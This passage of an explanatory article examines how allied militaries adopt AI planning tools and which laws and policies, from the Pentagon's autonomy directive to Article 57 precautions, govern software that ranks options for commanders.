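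CSET finds that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic. Allied governments face protests over contracts with American suppliers such as Palantir, and the dispute with Anthropic has added to doubts about their reliability. Several governments want "sovereign" AI under their own control. If each ally brings its own planning tool, a coalition headquarters could have three differently ranked lists of options for one evacuation, and would need to compare the assumptions behind them before using any of them.

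Approval can be quick when governments want it to be. NATO's version of Maven got its first security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, compared with up to 18 months on American networks. But security accreditation covers whether a system protects its data, not whether its recommendations are sound.

### Which rules cover advice

The best-known American rule, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It generally doesn't cover planning software that gives an officer a list of options, unless the software is part of a weapon system, for instance by pointing out targets to its operator. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent problem is now the spread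 of AI into wider uses such as planning, rather than autonomy itself.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover planning advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack, under the laws of war | Binding | Yes, whenever the advice leads to an attack |
| 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons | Pentagon policy | Generally no |
| Five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020 | Pentagon policy | Yes |
| International declaration on military AI, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
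| Treaty on autonomous weapons, which the UN Secretary-General wanted by 2026 | Proposal | No |

Policy is easier to change than law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in "test and evaluation" as operational risks. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team that can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Agent Network's promised testing may still be thorough, but an officer who receives the tool should ask which tests it went through and which were waived.

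The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding new limits on autonomous weapons, but for decision-support tools it holds instead that they should help people make the judgements the law requires without replacing those judgements. An officer who approves whatever option the tool ranks first would fail that standard, even though a person formally made the decision.

Under the laws of war, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and software can't take over that duty. The rule is in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. A commander under fire may have only seconds, and the law allows for that. A force that chooses when to start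 a war also chooses how much time its staff have for checking, which makes it harder to argue that a longer check wasn't feasible.

A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The mission reports to the UN Human Rights Council, which the White House dismissed as having achieved nothing for human rights. The finding isn't binding, and no court has ruled on whether staff who expect software to catch outdated intelligence have done everything feasible to verify a target.
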